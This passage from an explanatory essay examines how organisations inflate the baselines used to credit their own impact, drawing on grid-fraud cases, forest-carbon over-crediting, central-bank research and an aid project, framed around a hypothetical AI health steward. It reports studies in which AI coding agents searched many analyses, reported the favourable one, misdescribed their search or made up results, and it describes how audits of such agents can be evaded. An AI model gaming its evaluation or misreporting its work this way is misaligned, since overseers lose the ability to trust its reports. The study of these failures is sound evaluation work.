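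Lincoln admitted turning the generator down but denied fraud. It argued that no rule prohibited this, and that the generator was itself a form of demand response, so turning it down revealed how much power the mill would have used without it. FERC replied that a customer only had to run its plant as usual, and that fraud doesn't require breaking a specific rule. The meter readings were true, but in FERC's view Lincoln used its daily offers to falsely communicate that it was willing and able to cut its consumption. A steward that published only accurate figures could mislead the province in the same way, by implying that the comparison group had behaved normally.

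FERC recovered little of the penalties it imposed on the mills. It ordered Lincoln to pay $5 million and return the $379,016, but Lincoln didn't pay and later went bankrupt. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) left a bankruptcy court to decide how much Lincoln would pay. Rumford agreed to return its payments and pay a $10 million penalty, but it was also bankrupt, so FERC accepted the $2.8 million and a further $200,000. Neither mill admitted or denied fraud in its settlement. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* records that the consultant and his firm didn't settle until November 2020, for about $1.5 million in total.

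At Camden Yards, the Baltimore Orioles' baseball park, bystanders could see the manipulation. The stadium authority took part in an emergency programme run by PJM, another grid operator, through a company called Enerwise. PJM offered several ways to estimate what a customer would have used and told companies such as Enerwise to choose the most accurate. In 2009 Enerwise mostly chose one based on consumption in the hours around the emergency. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) reports testimony from stadium staff that Enerwise told them to "turn on everything" they could beforehand. On 24 September 2010, when the Orioles weren't playing there, PJM declared an emergency that would start in two hours, and the stadium lights came on immediately. The lights inflated the baseline and added to demand just as the grid was heading into an emergency.

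Witnesses in Baltimore told PJM about the lights, and PJM refused to let Enerwise use that method for any of the year's three emergencies. Neither Enerwise nor the stadium was paid for the lights in 2010, and the stadium met its commitment under a different baseline. Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty and spend $500,000 on better metering and controls, without admitting or denying a violation. It also gave up $20,726 in profit, but that profit came from promising the output of a backup generator that the stadium couldn't reliably run.

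Chao (2011) analysed the underlying incentive in *Demand response in wholesale electricity markets*, and argued that baselines calculated from past consumption encourage customers to inflate them. A simple version of the calculation explains why. Suppose a customer uses an extra $x$ megawatts for $n$ hours while the operator measures its baseline, at a net cost of $c$ per megawatt-hour. It then collects a price $p$ on those $x$ megawatts for $m$ later hours. Its profit is

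$$x(mp - nc).$$

Lincoln inflated its baseline for five days and collected payments for roughly 25 times as many days. The scheme would have made money even if the extra power had cost 20 times as much per megawatt-hour as the supposed reductions earned. Chao favoured setting the baseline by contract instead, with customers buying their baseline quantity in advance and earning money only by selling back what they don't use. A higher baseline would then cost them more. Lincoln would have had to pay for 19 megawatts to sell back the 3 it never needed.

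A health steward's baseline is the number of deaths that would have happened without it, which can't be bought. The province could instead agree in advance on a formula for the baseline, such as one that uses the neighbouring provinces' death rates. The steward could still affect those rates. If it hired doctors away from the neighbouring provinces and their death rates fell by only 15% instead of 20%, the baseline would be 510 and the credited benefit 110. This could happen even if the steward hired the doctors only because its own clinics needed them, and all its figures were accurate. The neighbours' health ministries would know that their doctors had left, but they might have no reason to tell whoever was calculating the baseline.

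## How far can the choice of model alone move the answer?

*Selective modelling* means choosing whichever of several defensible models gives the preferred answer. The health steward could nearly double its credited benefit this way, even with accurate records and a method that would pass inspection.

### What the search adds

Suppose the steward has $K$ models of what would have happened without it. Each is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. A steward that picked a model at random would report the true counterfactual $C$ on average. A steward that reports the highest of the $K$ results has an expected baseline of

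$$C + s\,m_K,$$

where $m_K$ is the expected highest of $K$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. In the province, $C$ is 480 deaths per 100,000 and the observed rate is 400. If $s$ is 30, the results are as follows.

| Models tried | Expected baseline | Credited benefit | Credited ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 80 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 526 | 126 | 1.6 |
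| 100 | 555 | 155 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 577 | 177 | 2.2 |

Trying ten models gives the steward almost half the gain of trying a thousand, so it doesn't need much computing power. It gains more on questions where defensible models disagree widely, because the gain is proportional to $s$. If the steward tried 100 models and reported the most favorable estimate, an auditor who examined that model would find nothing wrong with its method, which is as sound as those of the other 99. To detect the selection, the auditor would have to know that the steward had tried the others.

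It takes only seven yes-or-no choices, such as whether to adjust for smoking or leave out a bad winter, to produce 128 models. If each choice moves the baseline up or down by about 11 deaths, the 128 baselines have a standard deviation of 30 and the highest is about 559. The steward could reach 559 by making each choice in its own favour, and each choice would look trivial on its own.

Real models share records and assumptions, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of $\rho$, the gain from picking the highest estimate shrinks to $s\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_K$, because an error common to all the models doesn't affect which estimate is highest. With 100 models, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the expected baseline from 555 to 533, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 504. But the common error remains. At a correlation of 0.9, it has a standard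 deviation of about 28, so a hundred models could agree closely and all be wrong by that much.

### How widely competent analysts differ

Researchers have measured how much estimates vary by giving many teams the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for those players to almost three times the odds. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, recount that 20 of the 29 teams found statistically significant evidence of bias, meaning a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

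Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in results. They also found little connection between the results and the researchers' prior beliefs. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, say that Borjas and Breznau (2026) later reported a strong correlation between the results and the teams' views on immigration policy.

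*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) covers the task closest to evaluating a steward. In the study, 146 teams estimated how much DACA, a US programme that lets some people who arrived illegally as children stay and work, raised the share of eligible people in full-time jobs. When the teams could choose their own methods, the median estimate was 3.0 percentage points. The middle half of the estimates ran from 1.4 to 5.1, and the full range was −4.9 to 66. The median standard error, which is meant to express a study's uncertainty, was only 0.7 points. A margin of error attached to a baseline can therefore leave out most of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model.

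If estimates of the steward's benefit had the same relative spread around 80, the middle half would run from about 37 to 136. With $s$ at 30, it would run from 60 to 100, so the example is fairly cautious by this standard. But all these studies measure how much analysts disagree, not how much they inflate their estimates. As Clancy points out in *One study many results*, publication in such projects doesn't depend on the findings, so the teams had no reason to pick the most striking one. A steward with a stake in the answer would be choosing from a range of estimates that disinterested teams produced without intending to.

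### Synthetic controls

Evaluators often have only one treated place, as with the province, and no single neighbour that resembles it. They can instead build a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of several untreated places, choosing the weights so that the average matches the treated place before the policy began. They then use the same weighted average as the baseline for the period after the policy began.

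Suppose three neighbouring provinces had death rates of 640, 580 and 530 in the year before the steward arrived, and have rates of 520, 450 and 425 now. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give 600 for the earlier year, which matches the steward's province, and a baseline of 480 now. But a fourth neighbour went from 600 to 540. Giving that neighbour all the weight matches the earlier year equally well and produces a baseline of 540. The evaluator could rule out this second weighting by requiring a match over ten years instead of one, or on age and smoking as well as deaths, and each requirement would lead to different weights.

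Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2020), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, examined how much room this leaves for searching. They proved that the room disappears as the pre-policy record grows longer, provided researchers keep to a certain class of models. In their simulations, however, considerable room remained when records were as short as those in typical studies. *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence* (2024) summarises their advice to report results for different sets of past outcomes and other variables, and to discard models that match only the average past outcome. Two neighbours can have the same average death rate even if the rate is rising in one and falling in the other. A checklist in *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) likewise includes whether a study tested other choices of variables and how well its synthetic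 control fitted before the policy began.

### Deaths averted by Covid-19 vaccines

Published estimates that rest on different assumptions can differ by much more than a factor of two. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. Fitting the model to excess deaths instead of officially reported Covid deaths raised the estimate to 19.8 million. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025) estimated 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, for a much longer period.

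The estimates cover different periods, which makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. Ioannidis and colleagues placed 57% of the averted deaths in the period when the Omicron variant was dominant, which began around the end of the year Watson studied. That leaves about 1.1 million averted deaths before Omicron, roughly a thirteenth of Watson's lower figure.

Watson and colleagues simulated how the virus would have spread without vaccines, so their total includes people protected by other people's vaccination. They kept people's contacts and government restrictions as they really were, even though many more people would have been dying. Ioannidis and colleagues instead combined estimates of how many people in each age group caught the virus, how often it killed them and how much vaccination reduced that risk. They chose more conservative values for the last two. Both groups concluded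 that vaccines saved millions of lives, but a health ministry could have cited a peer-reviewed paper whether it wanted to justify its vaccine budget or cut it.

### AI agents with the same data

Many-analyst studies used to be too expensive to repeat often. One with 164 finance teams took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar study for $1,558 in about 25 hours, using 150 AI coding agents, which write and run their own analysis programs. The agents analysed ten years of trading in a US stock-market fund. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it growing by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it shrinking by 4.6%. The answer may also change when the analyst keeps the same method. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a language model's outputs varied between runs with the same settings.

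The agents' choices were also correlated. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58% of the human teams calculated relative changes. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit trend lines. Most agents running on one version of Anthropic's Claude measured market efficiency one way, and all of those on another version measured it a different way. A steward might therefore have much less choice among a thousand of its own runs than among a thousand independent models.

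Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 analyses of three datasets by agents running on four language models, and varied the instructions from sceptical to openly confirmation-seeking. Agents given the most confirmation-seeking instructions found support for the hypothesis more often than sceptical agents did, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect.

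Gunsilius and colleagues applied a milder pressure to newer models. They simulated about 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". An analyst who chose a single test in advance would find a significant effect about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and its GPT-6-Luna in 98%. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured at two dates. Checking 18 independent outcomes would produce at least one false finding about 60% of the time, so three of the four models must also have searched through subgroups or methods.

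Nudges don't always work, and results about particular models go out of date quickly. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment in which agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas had reported results that suited their personas. They reproduced the effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it vanished with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. On a dataset about minimum wages, Sonnet 5.5 also declined to lead with the most significant of the roughly 30 results it had looked at. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose the result closest to a hypothesis. One of them changed only its verdicts, which a reader could check against its estimates. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports a worse problem than selection, in which two agents under similar instructions dropped their correct judgment that an analysis couldn't be completed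 and made up plausible results.

These experiments show that current systems will search through analyses and report a favourable one without being told to cheat. The systems may also describe the search inaccurately. In one run, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and chose the one with the "clearest negative estimate", but described its search as "not a result-driven decision". When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on parts of the data, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result was significant. However, none of the agents in these experiments was evaluating itself, and most of the experiments concern whether an effect exists rather than how large it is.

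### Whether reviewers noticed

Reviewers did best when they could see the whole search. In Bertran and colleagues' study, an AI auditor read each agent's full transcript and rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking analyses but less than a quarter of the others. This narrowed the gap between the sceptical and confirmation-seeking agents but didn't close it, and the auditor still passed more than 40% of the analyses by agents explicitly told to search for support.

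Reviewers who assess each method separately have more trouble detecting selective reporting. In the minimum-wage test, Gunsilius and colleagues had one AI model review thousands of analyses by GPT-6-Luna agents and a second check its verdicts. The first judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, and the second raised this to 99.5%. Yet the agents had chosen each way of measuring employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. The reviewers may still have been right about the methods, because an agent can try several sound methods and choose one for its result.

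Reviewers' advice didn't bring analysts' estimates closer together either. Peer review had no detectable effect on the DACA teams' estimates. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 42% of the agents changed their measure after written AI reviews, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. The spread collapsed within some groups of measures only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied those reports. If a province's AI reviewers could read the steward's report before making their own estimates, they might copy it too, and their agreement would then be little evidence that the steward was right.

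### Specifying the model in advance

The province could require the steward to commit to one model before seeing its result, which is called *pre-specification*. An unbiased model chosen this way adds nothing to the baseline on average, whatever the value of $s$.

A written description may not fully specify the model. In the second round of the DACA study, the organisers told the teams which groups to compare. The range covered by the middle half of the estimates, the paper's headline measure, grew from 3.1 to 4.0 percentage points, largely because some teams didn't follow the instructions exactly. In the third round the organisers also supplied cleaned data, and the range fell to 2.4, although Huntington-Klein and colleagues report that the fall in variance was not statistically significant. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the analytic choices that Bertran and colleagues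 recovered from AI agents' work fell outside their fixed list, including one that changed a conclusion. The province would be safer requiring a finished program that turns raw records into a baseline, including the rules for missing and duplicate entries.

The steward also has to commit to a program before searching, because otherwise it could try 1,000 programs in private and register the one with the most favorable result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional registration can't protect analyses that use language models, and proposes registering them to run on the next model. For the province, the equivalent is to apply the registered program to deaths that occur after registration.

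### Publishing every model

Another remedy is to publish every defensible model's result. If the 100 models in the example are independent and unbiased, their median will be close to 480, and readers will see that 555 is at the extreme of the range. Doing this has become cheap. Gao and Xiao had AI agents list the defensible choices behind ten published papers, screen out the invalid ones and run 1,755 combinations, for $28 to $96 per paper. For two of the papers, none of the combinations supported the published conclusion.

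Whoever decides what counts as a separate model can still bias the result. If the steward added 50 slightly different copies of its favourite model to the 100, the median would rise from 480 to about 500. Gao and Xiao warn that their method counts each combination once, however closely it resembles others, and that a model nobody proposes has no influence. The province could have an independent estimator draw up the list of models, or ask for a range that holds under weaker assumptions instead of a single number.

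A self-reported list can't establish how much an agent searched. In the minimum-wage test, GPT-6.1-Sol's count of its own tests ranged from 6 to 194 across reruns on parts of the data. Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent hundreds of times on random parts of the data and measuring how much more often it picks the same analysis when the result is favourable. Correcting for this reduced GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to 5% in the simulated trials. It also made real effects harder to detect, and the corrected test found a moderate effect 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test fixed in advance. The method also assumes that the agent describes its analyses accurately and selects among them consistently, so a steward that recognised the reruns as a test could defeat it.

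### Freezing the baseline before the steward starts

The province could fix the baseline before handing over the health service, while it still has its own epidemiologists and the steward has no results to defend. Freezing a number is simple but risky. Freezing 600 would have committed the province to the steward's preferred baseline and credited the steward with the effect of the heart drug. If there were an epidemic, the same number could make a good steward look harmful.

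A frozen formula based on the neighbouring provinces' death rates adapts better. Whoever writes the formula can still search for a favourable model, but can only exploit differences that are predictable at the time. Suppose half the variance in the 100 models' errors is predictable, for instance because some neighbours' death rates were already falling more slowly. A company that chose the formula for its own steward would then add about 53 deaths to the baseline, compared with the 75 it could add by choosing after seeing the results. An independent estimator with no preferred answer would add nothing on average.

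Formulas also go out of date as neighbours merge their hospitals or adopt stewards themselves, and each revision means choosing a model again. The province could ask the independent estimator to choose the replacement without seeing how each candidate would change the steward's credited benefit, and publish the old and new baselines side by side for several years.

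## What happened when human institutions estimated their own impact?

Fixing a baseline in advance achieves little if the organisation that fixes it profits from a high one. For years, developers of forest-carbon projects predicted how much forest would disappear without their projects, then sold credits for the difference between that prediction and the actual loss. Researchers have since checked dozens of these predictions against forests that no project protected. They have also examined central banks that studied their own bond purchases, and an aid project that reported its own success in African villages.

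### How forest projects set their baselines

A REDD+ project (short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation) protects an area of tropical forest and sells credits, often to companies that want to offset their own emissions. Each credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that would otherwise have entered the atmosphere. Verra, a non-profit in Washington, runs the largest certification scheme. Most existing projects used one of four baseline methods it had approved.

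An intact forest has almost no history of deforestation from which to predict its future. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) describes how developers instead chose a reference area outside the project, measured how quickly its forest had disappeared, typically over ten years, and carried that rate forward as an average or a trend. Two of the methods applied the predicted rate to the project in proportion to its size. The two most popular methods used a risk map, which ranked every patch of forest in the region by risk and assigned the predicted clearing to the riskiest patches first. The clearing that the map placed inside the project's boundary became the baseline.

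Some years later, the developer measured how much forest the project had actually lost and claimed credits for the difference. Auditors paid by the developer checked the figures before Verra issued the credits. The developer also chose the reference area, which served as the comparison group. Three of the four methods required this area to resemble the project within set limits, such as 10% or 20% on features like slope. The fourth set no such limits, and one project that used it, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, had a reference area about 650 kilometres away that apparently had more people and was closer to major markets.

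### What independent evaluations found

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects, which made up 45% of the projects producing credits by 2020. For each project, the evaluators found unprotected forest that had been similar before the project began in features such as slope, travel time and past clearing. They then used satellite images to measure, rather than predict, how much of that forest had since been lost. Some matched individual plots, and others built synthetic controls.

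Most of the projects seem to have done some good. Thirty-six of the 44 lost less forest than their comparison areas, though the reduction was statistically significant for only 12 of the 42 projects with more than one estimate. The other eight lost more, and the difference was statistically significant for one. But together the projects claimed to have prevented 10.7 times as much deforestation as the evaluations found (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

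The average over-crediting ratio for individual projects was much lower, at 4.1 (interval 2.7 to 7.0). This average counts every project equally and leaves out those with no measured benefit, for which the ratio is meaningless. The figure of 10.7 adds up hectares, so large projects dominate it, and it also subtracts the losses at projects that did worse than their comparison areas. Without the nine biggest issuers of credits, the ratio is about 4. The 10.7 is therefore the more relevant figure for a randomly chosen credit, and a ratio of about 4 is more typical of a randomly chosen project. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had claimed less than they achieved.

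A separate 2025 estimate leads to the same conclusion. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, evidence of avoided deforestation supports only about 13.2% of tradable credits, a ratio of about 7.6 tradable credits to each supported one.

Baselines much less than ten times too high could produce ratios like these. Among the 17 projects with the fullest records, the median project claimed to have saved 0.95% of its forest each year, compared with an independent estimate of 0.18%. The median comparison area lost 0.41% a year. Projects typically reported losing about 0.17% a year, so their baselines must have been around 1.1%. This calculation is rough because medians don't add up exactly, but it suggests that baselines nearly three times too high produced claims about five times too large.

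The evaluators gained nothing from the number of credits, but they weren't independent of one another. Five of the six evaluations came from researchers who also worked on the synthesis. A mistake common to their methods could affect most of the estimates.

### Where the excess came from

Swinfield and colleagues used the same 17 projects to work out how much each part of the developers' method had contributed. They started from the independent estimate and replaced its components with the developers' own, one at a time.

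| Ingredient replaced | Forest saved, % per year | Share of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent estimate) | 0.18 | |
| Measurement of clearing inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| Comparison area, replaced by the developer's reference area | 0.64 | +57% |
| Satellite data for the reference area, adjusted to match the developers' maps | 0.35 | −37% |
| Past clearing, replaced by the developer's forecast | 0.95 | +78% |

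The negative entry may be due to the developers' maps, which showed only 58% as much clearing inside the projects as the satellite data the researchers used. If the maps also missed clearing in the reference areas, the developers started from a lower rate than the satellite data would have given them, and their forecasts account for more of the gap.

Reference areas were generally easier to reach and less forested than the projects. In 82% of cases, they included places more accessible than anywhere inside the project. At one site in Peru, the reference area lay just outside the project boundary, but the nearest health facility was 14 hours away on average, compared with 25 hours from inside the project. Loggers and farmers clear accessible forest first, so the comparison was unfair.

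The breakdown is much less certain than the overall finding of over-crediting. With only 17 projects, most of the steps weren't statistically significant. Reference areas lost forest 1.69 times as fast as the independent comparison areas, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. The adjustment for the developers' maps is also an inference, because project documents rarely report how much clearing the developers measured in their reference areas. The share assigned to forecasting is whatever remained, and without the map adjustment it would be about 40% instead of 78%.

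Changing the method while holding the project fixed gives better evidence that forecasting mattered. West and colleagues constructed seven baselines for each of four projects, using only options that Verra's methods allowed. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. The ratio was about 25 for the projects in Peru and Brazil, 5 for the one in Congo and 3 for the one in Colombia. For the Brazilian project, two risk-mapping algorithms distributed the same predicted rate of clearing, but one put 8,713 hectares inside the boundary over five years and the other put 320. The developer's official figure was 3,199. In Congo and Colombia, the official baselines were higher than all seven alternatives.

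West and colleagues used different satellite data from the developers, which explains part of these gaps. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch paid for the research. But the main finding, that the rules permitted such different baselines, holds whether or not West and colleagues chose the right one.

Developers checked a risk map by using it to predict clearing over a past period and comparing the prediction with what had happened. Early versions of the two popular methods required a score of 40% to 80% on this test, depending on the landscape, but later versions set much lower thresholds. In a review of nine projects, the best score was 11.7% and three were below 1%, yet all nine baselines had passed validation.

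None of this shows how many developers meant to inflate their baselines. Swinfield and colleagues point out that both developers and certifiers had financial reasons to prefer more credits, and that most projects could have used an approved method or setting that gave a more credible estimate. *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world*, a post by members of the team, describes choices that all leaned towards over-crediting, sometimes inadvertently. Competition may also have favoured high baselines, even if every developer believed its own. A developer with a modest baseline would have had fewer credits to sell from the same forest, and so less money to start the next project.

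### Verra's objections

In January 2023 the Guardian reported that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. The article relied on three studies, two led by Thales West and one by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño. In a technical review responding to the article, Verra called it and both West studies "patently unreliable", but found the third study moderately reliable.

Verra fairly complained that the journalists had calculated the article's headline figure themselves without publishing the calculation. It also objected that they had compared the Guizar-Coutiño results with developers' predictions from before their projects started, even though projects usually receive fewer credits than predicted. In their later synthesis, Swinfield and colleagues avoided this problem by taking developers' claims from the monitoring reports behind the credits, and they still found a large excess.

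Verra also pointed out that the studies contradicted each other. Of 12 Brazilian projects that both examined, West's study found that 4 had reduced deforestation and Guizar-Coutiño's found that 11 had. This is a serious disagreement about whether particular projects did any good, but it matters less for the size of the claims, because one estimate can fall just below zero and another just above it while both are far below what the project claimed. Swinfield and colleagues pooled the evaluations and found that, of the 42 projects with more than one independent estimate, 32 had claimed significantly more than those estimates.

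Another objection was that West's satellite data missed clearing in the comparison areas, which would make the independent baselines too low. Swinfield and colleagues tested a version of this objection in 36 project areas. A European Union dataset showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% on the developers' own maps. The difference disappeared under a broader definition of forest, so the EU data didn't show less clearing than the developers' maps under either definition. This is good evidence against the objection for the three evaluations that used the EU dataset, although the researchers couldn't repeat the test in the reference areas. It also doesn't directly address Verra's criticism of the different dataset used in one of West's studies.

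Verra's most fundamental objection was that the evaluators had matched comparison areas to projects on physical features, when deforestation also depends on farming practices, local industries and access to markets. Verra argued that developers choose forests under threat, and that the West studies compared them with forests under little threat. The remoteness of the projects in Swinfield's data suggests that many of them weren't under much threat either. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) asked how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain the over-crediting. For many projects it would have to be implausibly strong, according to the University of Oxford's *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets*. The estimate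 for any one project could still be wrong. Swinfield and colleagues, for instance, had to use travel times to healthcare in 2019 as a stand-in for land value, although most of the projects had started before then.

Verra itself has since cancelled more than 15 million excess credits from a project in Zimbabwe, after concluding that the area had faced much less deforestation than first estimated, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra concludes investigation into REDD project, finds 15 mln 'hot air' credits* (2025).

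### Handing the baseline to someone else

In November 2023 Verra released a method, VM0048, that stopped developers from setting their own baselines. Outside data providers now predict deforestation for a whole country or state from its past average. They then use a risk map to divide the total among all the forest in that area, so a higher baseline for one project leaves less for the rest of the forest. Verra manages the process and has shortened the time between baseline reviews from ten years to six.

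The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets quality standards for credits, approved the method in November 2024 (Verra, 2024). Four of the 26 members on the council's expert panel disagreed and published their reasons. Verra called some of their criticisms flawed and inaccurate.

The new method no longer relies on the developer's reference area and forecast, the two choices that seem to have caused most of the excess. But it still predicts future deforestation from past rates, which even a disinterested estimator can do badly. Suppose a state's deforestation rate falls steadily from 1% to 0.5% a year over the reference period and then stays at 0.5%. The baseline would be the average, 0.75%. A project that loses 0.4% a year would get credit for saving 0.35% of its forest annually when it had saved 0.1%. Swinfield and colleagues cite research in which deforestation in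 places without projects differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. These errors would cancel out over many places if they were random, but not if governments and developers tend to join when they expect deforestation to fall.

Developers also keep some influence. They can choose forests that they know to be safe but that the map shows as risky. *VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the carbon credit rating company Calyx Global, adds that developers still select the figure for how much carbon each hectare holds and measure how much forest their own project has lost. Verra subtracts that measured loss from the baseline, so an outside baseline doesn't help much if the developer can adjust the measurement.

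The reform has been slow to take effect. Carbon Pulse's *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions* (2025) reported that the first final maps, for two Brazilian states, arrived in June 2025. By mid-April 2026 there were maps for Peru and five Brazilian states, and 97 existing projects were due to switch eventually, but Verra hadn't yet issued any credits under the method. Projects can put off the switch by requesting verification within six months of a map's release. Only three of the five Peruvian projects then seeking verification were going to use the new map. Probably none of the four seeking it in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia were going to.

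Calyx Global estimated that 15 established Brazilian projects would receive about 40% fewer credits on average under the new maps, and that some would lose 90% or more. A 40% cut would mean that the old baselines gave these projects about 1.7 times as many credits as the new ones would. Swinfield and colleagues found much higher ratios of over-crediting. The two groups of projects aren't the same, so the comparison is loose, but the new baselines may still be too generous.

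Both West's and Swinfield's teams would prefer to calculate the baseline only after measuring what happens in comparison forests. This would account for new laws, droughts and changes in the price of beef. Developers would bear more risk, because they would have to raise money without knowing how many credits to expect.

### Central banks and quantitative easing

After the 2008 financial crisis, several central banks had cut short-term interest rates almost to zero but wanted to stimulate the economy further, so they created money and bought large quantities of bonds. This policy is known as *quantitative easing* (QE). It affects a whole economy at once, which leaves evaluators no unaffected area nearby to use as a comparison. They have to rely heavily on models of what output and prices would have been without QE, and many of the economists who build such models work for central banks.

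*Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková, Kempf and Pástor, 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. Every central-bank paper that estimated the effect on output found a statistically significant one, but only half of the academic papers did. The central-bank papers also reported larger effects on output and inflation, and described their results more favourably in their abstracts. Central-bank researchers who found larger effects on output later had better careers. In a survey, central banks reported that their managers took a substantial part in producing research.

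There are innocent explanations for some of this. Central-bank economists may understand the policy better than academics do, which could make their larger estimates more accurate. Economists who believe in QE may also be more likely to join a central bank. And a researcher might earn promotion for a careful paper that happened to find a large effect. Nobody has measured the true effect, so the gap between the two groups is weaker evidence of inflated estimates than the forest-carbon ratios, which compare a prediction with what evaluators later observed.

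Weale and Wieladek (2023) reanalysed the data and found that some of the differences were no longer statistically significant when they gave less weight to extreme estimates. They had an interest of their own, since both had worked at the Bank of England and had published an estimate in 2016 that bond purchases worth 1% of US national income raised output by 0.58%. Fabo and colleagues replied that there was no good reason to discount the extreme estimates, most of which came from influential central-bank papers in respected journals. They added that central banks had used those papers to explain QE to the public.

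If Weale and Wieladek are right, the typical central-bank economist may not have been much more favourable to quantitative easing than the typical academic. But the public may have heard mainly about the highest estimates.

### The Millennium Villages Project

The Millennium Villages Project began in the mid-2000s under the economist Jeffrey Sachs. It gave villages in ten African countries fertiliser, clinics, mosquito nets, schools and clean water all at once, to show that the combination could end extreme poverty. In 2010 the project published results for its first three years, based mostly on comparisons of villages before and after it arrived. Many of the improvements were large.

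*When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?* (Clemens and Demombynes, 2011) used national household surveys to show that many of the same outcomes had also been improving around the project's sites in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria. Mobile phone ownership, for example, had risen both in the Kenyan villages and across rural Kenya. Comparing the villages with their surroundings gave much smaller estimates of the project's effect.

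Clemens and Demombynes didn't regard their own comparison as rigorous either. The project had chosen its villages by judgment, picked comparison villages later, and collected no data from them at the start. Collecting that data would have been cheap, but nobody could do it afterwards. The omission therefore did more lasting damage than the favourable report, which critics could correct.

The Millennium Villages Project soon had to correct another estimate. In 2012 members of the project reported in the *Lancet* that deaths among young children had fallen by 22% in the villages, and that child mortality was falling three times as fast there as in the countries as a whole. Critics including Clemens and Demombynes noticed that the national figures didn't match the years in which the project had been running. In recent years, national child mortality had been falling much faster, at about the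 same rate as in the villages. The project's researchers acknowledged the mistake and withdrew the claim. Neither the project's own team nor the journal's reviewers had caught the error, which favoured the project, as an unexamined error would tend to.

The final evaluation used better methods, and its results were more favourable than the critics might have expected. Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Millennium Villages Project*, selected comparison villages retrospectively, using data on their condition before the project. The team included outside statisticians as well as Sachs. Of 40 outcomes, 30 were significantly better in the project's villages, with the largest gains in agriculture and health. However, the project had no significant effect on poverty, measured by household consumption, and its villages met only a third of its targets.

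A team from outside the project evaluated a later site in northern Ghana and collected data from comparison villages from the beginning. *Aiming High and Falling Low* (Masset et al., 2020) reports that the project had limited benefits there and no effect on poverty, child mortality or undernutrition. Results from one site can't overturn results from ten, but the evaluators had the best data at this one.

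### What carries over to an AI steward

The forest projects and the villages had mostly done some good, but they claimed far more than they had achieved. Someone who checked only whether they had helped would have found that they had, and might have accepted the inflated claims too. A health steward that visibly saves lives could overstate its benefit in the same way. In all three cases, the dispute was mainly about the comparison, and critics could make their case without showing that anyone had falsified an outcome.

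These cases are well known partly because critics found something wrong, so they don't show how often institutions inflate their impact, or by how much on average. The over-crediting ratio of 10.7 for a set of forest projects is not an estimate of the ratio for an AI steward.

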